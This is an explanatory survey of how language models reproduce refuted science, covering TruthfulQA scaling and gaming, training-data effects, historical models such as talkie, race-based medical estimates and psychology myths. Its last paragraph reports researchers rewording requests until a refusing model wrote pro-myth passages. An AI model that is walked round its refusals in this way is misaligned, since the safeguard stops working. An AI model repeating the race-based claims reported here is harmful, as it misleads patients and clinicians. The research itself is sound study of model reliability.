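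Four other winners involved memorised text that conflicted with the prompt. In one, the prompt redefined π as 462 and asked a question that depended on the new value, and larger models were more likely to answer incorrectly. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model could similarly keep repeating mistaken conventional wisdom even if the prompt supplies newer information. For example, a model could keep relying on a retracted paper after the user pastes in the retraction notice. None of the winning tasks tested this directly, and their designers built them specifically to make large models fail.

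The downward trend did not always continue. On several of the winning tasks, Google's PaLM models got worse with size and then improved at the largest sizes. Lin and colleagues later added TruthfulQA results for four newer model families, and scores on the multiple-choice version rose at the largest sizes for Anthropic's models, OpenAI's InstructGPT and DeepMind's Gopher. Anthropic had trained its model to answer as it would if a prompt had asked it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that extra training, the model still got worse as it grew. Because this comparison used the same family of models, it is good evidence that post-training reversed the trend. Gopher's result suggests that the choice of training text also matters, since DeepMind had filtered its corpus more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources, but Gopher also differed from GPT-3 in other ways.

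*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, January 2025) reported that the most capable models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often had the highest scores. In *ConflictScore* (2026), OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b scored about 85 when it revised its answers using retrieved documents. The claim that larger models are less truthful therefore describes the text predictors of 2021 and shouldn't be applied to today's assistants.

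High scores on TruthfulQA are also weaker evidence than they look. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Evans and colleagues responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) tested that version with a classifier that used only six surface features of the answers, such as their length and number of negative words. It picked the correct answer 68.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Counting negative words helped it most, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often that something does not happen.

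Namjoo and colleagues also cite a small language model, trained on such tests, that reached 83 per cent without seeing the questions. Some of that score may reflect real knowledge, since an answer such as "vampires are not real" can be judged on its own. A model may also have trained on TruthfulQA's questions, since *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for auditing tests, detected 47 per cent of them online. And a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles most discredited science, because the questions mostly cover popular misconceptions and hardly touch subjects such as the arguments that nineteenth-century physicists gave for the ether.

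### Frequency, consistency and cues to reliability

Whether a model prefers a false answer can depend on more than how common that answer is. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied this by training small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If a model only copied frequencies, it would give the correct solution half of the total probability it assigned to the correct solution and all possible wrong ones.

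When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0 per cent in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors all followed one false rule, it got 48.8 per cent, or 49.3 per cent when the solutions were the same length. Larger models, of up to 3.08 billion parameters, gave similar results. When the errors were consistent, the model favoured the more frequent kind of solution. With 40 per cent correct solutions and 60 per cent consistent false ones, it gave the false solution more probability in 72 per cent of pairs. With 20 per cent correct, it did so in 90 per cent.

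Discredited theories resemble a consistent false rule more than random errors. Phrenology manuals largely agree about where the organs are, and ether textbooks derive further results from the same assumptions. So pretraining may do little to filter them out. But Krestnikov also built one consistent false rule that competed somewhat less well with the truth, and withdrew an earlier explanation after further tests contradicted it. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and the problems were self-contained, whereas a real corpus includes relativity and much other modern physics that counts against the ether.

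The style of a text affects what a model learns from it. In *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them in different styles. After further training on this text, the model Llama 2 gave more probability to the newspaper version than to the social-media version in 60.7 per cent of tests, and favoured well-spelled text over badly spelled text in 59.5 per cent. It showed little preference between newspapers and scientific reports. If the same holds for real text, a model may favour a formal textbook on racial types over an informal forum post that refutes it.

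Li and colleagues traced the preference to agreement between sources. They labelled biographies with invented newspaper names and arranged for one group of newspapers to agree with most of the other text. When new facts conflicted, the model favoured the newspapers in that group. Making novels agree with the majority nine times out of ten also reversed the model's preference for newspaper style over novels. A model can therefore learn to discount a type of source, but it does so based on agreement with most of its training text, so it would favour a myth that most sources repeat.

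*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) reports a related effect with explicit labels. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements about who each alias was. They marked statements that matched the other training text with one random tag and statements that didn't with a second. They then trained the model on new tagged statements, with no other text to check them against. The model learned more from those with the first tag, so the earlier training had changed how it learned from later text.

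The effect was small and depended on word order. On one test, statements with a new tag did even better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. When they made the reliable tag right only 95 per cent of the time, the model absorbed false statements with that tag more than true statements with the unreliable one. A model could similarly absorb false claims about race from a 1911 encyclopedia that is right about rivers and battles. This is speculation, because Krasheninnikov and colleagues used toy data and no one has traced the effect through the pretraining of a large model.

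Repetition can override such cues. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting statements in the prompt. The models generally followed governments and newspapers over individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's statement could reverse this preference. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), no model consistently followed the trustworthy source, and Llama models tended to follow whichever source came first. Both studies tested text in the prompt, so their results apply more directly to retrieval than to pretraining. In pretraining, a claim can recur because many people wrote it, because a developer used the same document several times, or because someone planted copies.

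### How a model infers who is writing

Ordinary text has no tags to mark reliable writers, but a model can lower its loss by working out from the first few sentences what kind of writer it is dealing with. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show why with a simple corpus. Each text makes two claims. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first claim to judge which kind of text it has reduces its average loss on the second by

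−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

assuming there are many possible wrong answers. With logarithms to base 2, this comes to one bit when half the texts are true and about 0.08 of a bit when 99 per cent are. Even at 99 per cent, a small model trained on such text learned the distinction, though it memorised the facts first and began to separate true texts from false ones much later.

They then tested Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on questions about which languages people speak. The right answer was less than a quarter as likely when the prompt began with two false sentences as when it began with two true ones. The mixture formula predicts this, since false sentences make it more likely that the text comes from an unreliable source.

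It is harder to establish whether false claims cluster in real text. In a set of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of events labelled "certain-false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this type record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they only loosely indicate false claims. "True" in this research also means only what most of the training text supports, so a model trained on the physics books of 1880 could treat the existence of the ether as true.

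*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group writers who tend to be accurate, and writers who tend not to be, into separate "personas". The researchers could predict whether the Alpaca model would answer a question truthfully from its internal activity as it processed the question, before it began to answer. Their predictions were better than chance but far from perfect, scoring about 65 per cent on a measure that combines two kinds of error.

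They also trained Alpaca on true answers to four fifths of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest, which covered other facts. An automatic judge rated 39 per cent of Alpaca's answers truthful before this training and 74 per cent after. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10 per cent. Human judges gave lower scores but saw the same pattern. Similar amounts of training on ordinary question-and-answer data did not help, so the improvement did not come just from practice at answering questions.

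The gain may partly reflect a habit of answering "no", which Joshi and colleagues acknowledge is often correct on TruthfulQA. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. After training on false answers, they fell to 31 per cent, a much clearer change. Making the model unreliable in general seems to have been easier than making it reliable.

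### Knowing a theory and endorsing it

Here, a model knows a theory if it can state the theory's claims and work out what follows from them, even if it doesn't endorse the theory. Pretraining gives a model this knowledge, and the pretrained model can also endorse the theory, depending on the prompt. Post-training mostly aims to change what the assistant says in its own voice.

In another experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained small models on sums written by invented authors, some of whom usually read an operator correctly while others usually misread it. Just before a model answered, they could recover the right result from its internal activity 92 to 100 per cent of the time and the wrong result 79 to 96 per cent of the time, whether the author was reliable or not. Unrelated results were much harder to recover. The model had apparently computed both answers and then gave the one that fitted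 the author. If large models work this way, post-training can change which answer they give without teaching them anything new or removing what they have learned.

A standard method of post-training points to the same conclusion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to earn a high reward *r*, based on people's ratings, but usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the pretrained model. If training fully succeeds, the probability of an answer becomes proportional to

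*p*₀(answer) × exp(*r*/β),

where *p*₀ is the probability the pretrained model gave it. Suppose the reward for denying phrenology exceeds the reward for affirming it by 4β. The odds of affirming it then shrink by a factor of about 55, and the invented 11.8 per cent from the modern question becomes about 0.24 per cent. If someone asks for a Victorian lecture instead, raters may give full marks for staying in character, in which case the 88 per cent hardly changes.

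This calculation treats each prompt separately, but real post-training also changes answers to prompts it didn't include, as it did with the questions in TruthfulQA. Developers also now use much heavier training than this formula assumes, which may change more than which voice the model writes in. But they have little reason to remove the model's knowledge of discredited theories. A historian who asks how Gall mapped the mind needs an accurate account of the mental organs he proposed, and so does someone writing a rebuttal. Because the model keeps that knowledge, it can write both for and against the theory.

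## What models trained only on old text show

A historical language model trains only on text published before a chosen year. If that year precedes the evidence that refuted a theory, the model can output text supporting the theory without having trained on any refutation. Comparing such a model with one trained on modern text is the closest thing researchers have to a controlled experiment on how training text affects a model's answers about science.

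### The models and what they could have read

The largest well-documented historical model is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin", with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. About half the gap disappeared when the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense to a reader in 1930. The two models scored similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy.

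TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Language Model from 1913*. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98 per cent of it from Harvard's Institutional Books. Most of the text dates from the nineteenth century. Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on text from before 1900. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, presents Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion parameters each. According to daily.dev, they were trained on 80 billion tokens and have cutoffs of 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

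These cutoffs come before some refutations and after others.

| Claim | Main evidence against it | GPT-1900 | TypewriterLM (1913) | talkie (1930) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light travels through an ether | Michelson–Morley experiment, 1887; special relativity, 1905 | Experiment only | Both | Both |
| Animals pass on acquired changes | Weismann, 1880s; genetics, from 1900 | Weismann only | Both | Both |
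| The skull reveals character | Flourens, 1840s; Broca, 1860s | Both | Both | Both |
| Races differ in innate rank | UNESCO statement, 1950; Lewontin, 1972 | Neither | Neither | Neither |

The entries are based only on dates, and nobody has counted how often the rebuttals appear in each corpus. They suggest that race science is best suited to the experiment, although the two later models may have trained on early critics such as Franz Boas, who published *The Mind of Primitive Man* in 1911. GPT-1900 is the most useful of the three for the ether. None of them is much use for phrenology, because its critics were in print long before 1900. If talkie endorsed phrenology, it would probably do so after training on the case against it, as a modern model would.

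### What the models have answered

Nobody appears to have systematically measured how often historical models endorse refuted theories. Luo and colleagues tested theirs on historical events, school science and common sense, while Levine and colleagues used standard benchmarks, events and programming problems. Neither report includes a model's answer about the ether, heredity, phrenology or the cause of a disease. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich and colleagues say that models like Ranke-4B reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably than modern models prompted to imitate that period, but they give no figures.

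The clearest published example of models reproducing an old prejudice is in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026). The paper describes small Polish-language models trained on text from before 1918. When prompted with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters produced a stock hostile figure, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. A model with 349 million parameters produced an imitation population study with made-up numbers, which listed 700,000 foreign Jews in the province but, three lines away, only 82,000 Jews in total. From the neutral prompt "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model produced a birth notice.

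These are single samples, and the first prompt named the subject. They show that a prompt can bring out the prejudice, but not how often it appears unprompted. The model took the hostile subject and scholarly tone from its corpus but made up the contradictory statistics, which shows that a historical model can do more than repeat its sources.

Some wrong answers come from a lack of knowledge, not from old beliefs. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what a wheel is, it answered "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive", a definition no Victorian would have accepted. A model of this size has learned less than a modern one. Luo and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions on school science, where guessing scores about 25 per cent, and with questions about historical events. They counted an event as recalled only if the model gave the right year and a correct detail that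 the question had not supplied.

| Model | School science | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 36.7% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 43.3% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| talkie | 55.8% | 34.5% | 0.0% |

The science scores are for the models before post-training, and the event scores are for their chat versions. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77.4 per cent on the science questions. If GPT-1900 gave a Lamarckian answer about giraffes, it might be imitating Lamarckians or just guessing, as GPT-3 did with multiplication.

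It is also hard to know which year an answer represents. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian who tested talkie before its release asked it 100 times what year it was. The median answer was about 1860. In reply to another question, talkie named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his likely successor. Prompts with more modern wording produced text closer to the 1920s. The mixture formula predicts this for a corpus that covers many decades. A talkie answer that supports the ether might therefore reflect the physics of 1860, when the evidence favoured the ether, even though the corpus also includes relativity.

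The same historian asked talkie 70 times about its profession, age and home. It usually described itself as a man, often a physician or journalist, and surprisingly often as living in London. These are roughly the people who got into print, so the model's answers are a poor guide to what the population believed, though readers may forget this. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral judgements. Those who used talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7, while those who used GPT-5.5 lowered theirs from 5.54 to 5.39. Yakura and colleagues warn that the model's answers do not establish what people of the time believed.

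### Leaks, bad scans and modern judges

Later facts get into a historical corpus when a catalogue gives the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues wrote a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases. Even so, an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version also gives some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

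Luo and colleagues traced some such leaks to library catalogues, which may date a periodical by the year it began. As a result, some volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter. TypewriterLM could generate text stating that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably because of a series on American mineral resources that started in 1882. An earlier version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in a congressional journal that started in 1789. The same flaw could easily let in later science, since much of it appears in long-running journals.

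The table's low scores for events after the cutoff are only partly reassuring. A model that recalls 6 per cent of the events it should know would also miss most later events that had leaked into its training data. Luo and colleagues also note that later social values are harder to detect than later events. This is a serious problem for tests on race science, because a few post-war books on race could change a model's answers without teaching it any date the test would catch.

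In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a Classical Chinese model only on books written before 1840, but found later writing in the training data that tests on the finished model had missed. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, which assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Redating the books and cleaning the text left 12,262 books. Liu then searched these for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used, and still found at least four late books, as well as a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The model's answers about disease could therefore draw on medicine from 1924.

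Transcription errors weaken historical models. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved 30 per cent of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic corrections raised this to 70 per cent. Newer transcription software, built on models that read images, is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages.

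Post-training can also bring in modern attitudes. Since old books contain no conversations with a chatbot, Levine and colleagues first made questions and answers from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then trained talkie using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge of its answers, and during this stage its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They trained it further on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of a modern web list. A judge like Claude might also give low marks to answers that rank the races, and so teach talkie to avoid them. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, but nobody has tested for this effect.

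GPT-1900's chat version learned from answers that a modern model had written freely. Luo and colleagues, by contrast, required every answer in TypewriterLM's post-training to use only words from a particular passage published before 1914, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". Modern models still wrote the first 1,000 questions and helped choose which question-and-answer pairs to keep. Researchers can avoid this modern influence by testing a model before post-training, but it will then be much worse at answering questions. Before post-training, talkie recalled 2.9 per cent of the events from before its cutoff, compared with 34.5 per cent afterwards.

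### What the talkie twins could measure

Probabilities offer a way to test a model that does not answer questions well. A researcher could give talkie and its twin, both before post-training, the same unfinished sentence about a theory. For each model, the researcher would compare the probability *p* of an ending that affirms the theory with that of an ending that denies it. The difference between the models is

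*D* = log [*p*(affirm) / *p*(deny)] for talkie − log [*p*(affirm) / *p*(deny)] for the twin.

If the affirming ending were four times as likely as the denial under talkie and a quarter as likely under the twin, *D* would be log 16, or about 2.8. A positive value means that affirming the theory is more likely, relative to denying it, under talkie than under the twin.

A positive *D* would not prove that the missing refutation caused it, because the twins' training texts also differ in scanning errors, style and subject matter. Yakura and colleagues observe that no available modern model differs from a historical one in its cutoff alone. Comparing several theories would help. Talkie's corpus probably contains the case against phrenology but not the main case against race science, so if refutations matter, *D* should be larger for race science. This comparison would still be rough, because far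 more writers defended race science than phrenology in the decades before 1931.

Models with successive cutoffs would give a cleaner test. Julian Huxley and Alfred Haddon attacked racial typology in *We Europeans* in 1935, so a researcher could compare the 1933 and 1939 versions of Ranke-4B. Liu made a similar comparison using historical events rather than scientific claims, training three 294-million-parameter models on corpora with different coverage and measuring how well they predicted Chinese court annals. For the model with an 1840 cutoff, bits per character relative to a modern model were 33 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. Adding later court records reduced this difference to 16 per cent, and the models with and without these records began to diverge in the 1820s, where the added records start. Such comparisons can therefore detect what a particular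 set of texts adds.

### Asking a modern model to write like an old one

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1913 would be much cheaper than training one only on old text, but Göttlich and colleagues argue that no prompt can fully remove its knowledge of later events. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that prompting also fails to reproduce the style of the period.

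They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A classifier they had trained on dated American prose then estimated when each continuation was written. The estimates peaked in the twenty-first century for GPT-4o and in the early twentieth for the real books. The researchers measured the gap between the two sets of estimates with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 when they gave GPT-4o one example of period prose and 0.350 when they gave it 20. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model they had trained on books from 1880 to 1914.

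Further training worked better than prompting. Training GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from the period reduced its divergence to 0.002. People were better than the classifier at telling real passages from generated ones. In a separate test, Underwood and colleagues chose passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as beri-beri, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin B1 that writers then often blamed on a fungus. They showed experts a real passage beside answers from three modern models and asked which was real. The experts chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the answer from a specially trained GPT-4o-mini 30 per cent, the one from ordinary GPT-4o 10 per cent and the one from ordinary GPT-4o-mini 4 per cent.

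This is good evidence that prompted imitations are a poor substitute for historical models. It doesn't establish much about whether a modern model retains old beliefs, because a model could defend the ether in modern prose, or describe light in Edwardian prose without mentioning the ether. Later knowledge did intrude on the imitations. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of the answers included disclaimers, for example that something was "not yet known" in 1914. But all the modern models that Underwood and colleagues tested had been through post-training, which encourages a modern assistant's voice. A modern model without post-training might follow the old prose more closely, as the mixture formula suggests.

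In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for old beliefs more directly. They had Llama 3.3, a modern model with 70 billion parameters, play ten historical figures and five typical people of past eras. For each character they wrote false claims, some that the character would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous ether transmits light waves, and some that the character would have rejected. They also used a probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones based on a model's internal activity.

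After training on 300 in-character answers for each role, Llama 3.3 identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time. Yet the probe's score for the period's false beliefs moved only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. The researchers then made the model assert each claim and asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." It stood by the period's false beliefs 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for true statements that the character would have accepted. It almost never stood by falsehoods that the character would have rejected.

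The role therefore made the model somewhat more likely to defend errors that fit the period, but it usually gave them up under mild pressure. After more intensive character training, however, it defended the period's false beliefs 62 per cent of the time, and the probe's score moved by 0.12. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that the probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds. Still, both kinds of evidence indicate that ordinary role-play is shallow and that training can make an old belief more persistent.

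If GPT-1900 endorsed the ether, it could be repeating the best-supported view in its corpus, which includes the Michelson–Morley experiment but should contain nothing on relativity. Llama 3.3, by contrast, was trained on modern physics, so if it endorsed the ether while playing Darwin, the likely cause would be the role. If it did so in answer to a plain question, the cause might be a misleading prompt, poor post-training or false text that outnumbers the corrections. Adding an account of relativity to the prompt could help to separate these cases. GPT-1900 would then have evidence that its corpus lacked, although so small a model might not be able to use it. Llama 3.3 would have no new evidence, so a change in its answer would suggest that it already had the relevant knowledge and that the original question had not brought it out.

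## What models say when asked directly about refuted theories

Most people who ask a chatbot about an old claim ask a plain question, without opening in Victorian-style prose or giving the model a character to play. Researchers have tested models with plain questions about race-based medicine, popular psychology myths and retracted papers, but apparently not about phrenology, the ether or Lamarckian inheritance. Developers have since replaced most of the models tested, so the scores mostly describe older models. The differences between claims are more informative, because the same model can reject one refuted claim and repeat another.

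### Race adjustments that medicine has withdrawn

Some of the tests concern formulas that doctors used until recently. Kidney specialists want to know how much fluid a patient's kidneys filter each minute. This is hard to measure, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up when the kidneys fail. The first widely used formula, from 1999, also gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same results. The justification, which *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* quotes, was that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". The formula that succeeded it in 2009 has the form

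estimate = *f*(creatinine, age, sex) × ε,

where ε is 1.159 for Black patients and 1 for everyone else. If *f* comes to 18, a Black patient's estimate is 20.9. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier could delay a Black patient's place in the queue.

In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new kidney formula without race. International guidelines now also advise against using race, according to *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer*. The race multiplier in the 2009 formula summarised a real average in the studies behind it. Specialists rejected the practice of applying that average to everyone recorded as Black, as well as the explanation based on muscle, which had little evidence. The 2009 formula is therefore a less clear-cut error than a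 claim that is simply false.

Clinics made a similar adjustment to lung tests. They compared the air a patient could blow out with an expected value, which they commonly set 10 to 15 per cent lower for Black patients, so damaged lungs could be classed as normal. The American Thoracic Society advised against this in 2023. Obstetric researchers also removed race in 2021 from a calculator that predicts whether a woman can give birth vaginally after a caesarean, and in 2023 the American Heart Association published a heart risk formula that does not use race.

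### Answers about race and the body in 2023

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (2023), Omiye, Lester and colleagues put nine questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude between May and August 2023. They asked each model every question five times, for a total of 45 answers per model, and cleared the conversation after each run. Two doctors checked every answer for debunked claims about race, and a third settled disagreements.

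Every model gave some race-based answers. When the researchers asked how to calculate the kidney estimate, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended including race, although the question had not mentioned it. Some answers gave the claim about muscle as the reason. The old lung-capacity adjustment appeared only when the question specified a Black man or woman. One GPT-4 answer put normal lung values for Black people 10 to 15 per cent below those for white people. The mixture formula would predict this effect of specifying race if most text discussing race and lung capacity together predates the change.

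All four models described a difference in skin thickness between Black and white people. No such difference exists, and Whitmore and Sago had measured similar thickness in Black and white women in 2000. GPT-4 correctly denied in all five runs that pain thresholds differ by race, while Claude sometimes gave a biological explanation for such a difference. All the models correctly denied that white people have larger brains.

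Timing explains some of these results, though not the answers about skin. The kidney task force issued its final report in September 2021, and OpenAI's models had trained mostly on text from before the end of that month. They had little chance to learn that the formula had changed, and none to learn about the lung statement of 2023. Omiye and colleagues suggest that human ratings during post-training may have corrected the answers on sensitive subjects with well-known misinformation, such as race and genetics. Five runs per question are too few to give a reliable error rate, but they show that a single test can miss an error.

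### Racial adjustments in later models

No published study appears to have asked the leading models of 2026 all nine questions. The closest is *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (2024), which put them to Google's medical models Med-PaLM and Med-PaLM 2. Med-PaLM 2 gave sound answers about lung capacity, brain size and the genetics of race, but the researchers still found some of the faults that Omiye and colleagues had reported.

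Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, measured the kidney adjustment more precisely. They did not ask about the formula. They invented 20,000 patients with random ages, sexes, races and creatinine levels, and asked three models to estimate each patient's filtration rate. They then fitted the equation

log(estimate) = terms for creatinine, age and sex + *B* log ε,

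where *B* is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for a White one. The fitted ε shows how much higher a model's estimate is for a Black patient than for a White patient with the same results.

| Source of the estimates | Multiplier for Black patients (ε) |
|---|---|
| 2009 formula | 1.159 |
| 2021 formula | 1 (no race term) |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's average estimate was 111.7, while the 2009 formula gives 97.4 for the same patients, so GPT-4 was evidently not just applying the formula. But the racial gap in its estimates was almost identical to the formula's, so it had apparently learned the gap without learning to do the calculation.

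Claude 3.5 Sonnet's multiplier was larger than the one the field had dropped, even though its training text ran to April 2024, two and a half years after the task force's report. The date of the training text therefore does not explain its results. The prompts may have encouraged the large multiplier by listing race beside the medical facts, but Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompts and its multiplier was close to 1. Han and colleagues also found racial gaps in estimates of lung function. They published in April 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are not evidence about current ones.

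Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same child, different risk*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.3, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3. They described two healthy ten-year-olds, said all other conditions were equal, and asked which child had the higher risk of obesity. Most of the seven models chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White child in most versions of the question. Obesity is more common among Black and Hispanic children in the United States, so the question does not test a refuted claim. But the answers suggest that recent models still use race as a predictor when the prompt has ruled out other differences.

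### False beliefs about race and ratings of pain

False beliefs about racial biology matter more if they affect medical treatment. In 2016 Kelly Hoffman and colleagues reported that half of a sample of White medical students and junior doctors accepted at least some false statements about biological differences between Black and White people. Those who did also rated a Black patient's pain lower than a White patient's.

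Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated this experiment with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro in March 2024 and compared the models with 222 medical trainees from Hoffman's study. For each trainee, they gave the model the same age, sex and year of training, then asked it to rate the pain of one Black and one White patient from 0 to 10. The model also rated 15 statements about race and biology, 11 of them false, from 1 (definitely untrue) to 6 (definitely true). Rating a false statement above 3, even as "possibly true", counted as a false belief.

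On average, Gemini Pro accepted 24 per cent of the false statements, GPT-4 accepted 9 per cent and the trainees accepted 12 per cent. Pain ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race overall. However, raters with more false beliefs were less likely to give the Black patient a high rating, and this link was similar for models and people. The odds ratio was 0.09, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.64. Comparing models with people is also difficult because a model given a description of a first-year medical student may be predicting how such a student would answer.

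A much larger test of pain ratings found no racial gap. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave medical cases to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They varied only the patient's race and sex, either stated or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 differences was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons across these models, and every difference in pain ratings was reliably smaller than one point out of ten. The opioid results were less precise, and a smaller study in the same paper could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The models differed far more from one another than by the patient's race or sex. The White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6 to 93 per cent of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

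This result concerns decisions, and a model could treat two patients alike but still describe a difference in their skin that does not exist. Other decision tests have found large effects. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (2026), changing the demographic labels on real case reports shifted GPT-4o's recommendations, with a reported "bias rate" of 90 per cent. Young and Matthews point out that models often change their answers when researchers repeat the same prompt, and that few audits measure this. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a shift comes from the label.

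Tests on faces show why a model's answers to direct questions need to be studied separately from its decisions. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026), GPT-5 made the choice the researchers expected in 94 per cent of 600 judgements of competence from faces. This is physiognomy in practice, but the result does not show how GPT-5 would answer if asked whether faces reveal competence.

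### Fifty psychology myths

Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, tested four models on the 50 statements in a 2009 book of psychology myths by Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues. The statements include the claims that people use only ten per cent of their brains, that handwriting reveals personality and that lie detectors are accurate. The researchers asked each model to answer "True" or "False" to each statement and then explain its answer.

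With neutral wording, the models accepted between 8 and 24 per cent of the myths. In a 2024 study by Elizabeth Meinz and colleagues of 150 psychology students, junior students accepted 63 per cent and senior students 51 per cent.

Koopman and Zuccon then varied the text they gave the model along with the statement. In one condition, they supplied the top result from a search of a large collection of web passages. In two others, they supplied a passage they had a language model write, which either explained why the statement was a myth or argued that it was true and left out any sign that it might be false.

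| Model | Statement alone | With a web passage | With a passage against the myth | With a passage for the myth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 20% | 0% | 65% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 16% | 8% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 10% | 0% | 51% |

The web passages helped less than the percentages may suggest. Each model judged only 50 statements, so the changes for Llama 3.3 and Gemini were one myth each, in opposite directions. Across all four models, accepted myths fell from 31 to 23 out of 200. The passages also came from a general collection, and Koopman and Zuccon note that a search of social media might find passages that spread the myths.

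One-sided passages had much larger effects. Gemini accepted 4 of the 50 myths when it saw only the statement, but about half of them after a passage in their favour. Llama 3.3 accepted nearly two thirds of the myths with a passage in their favour and none with one against them, which fits the earlier evidence that models learn both sides of a dispute. Llama 4's answers barely changed. For eight myths, the model writing the passages at first refused to argue the false side, and the researchers reworded the request until it complied.

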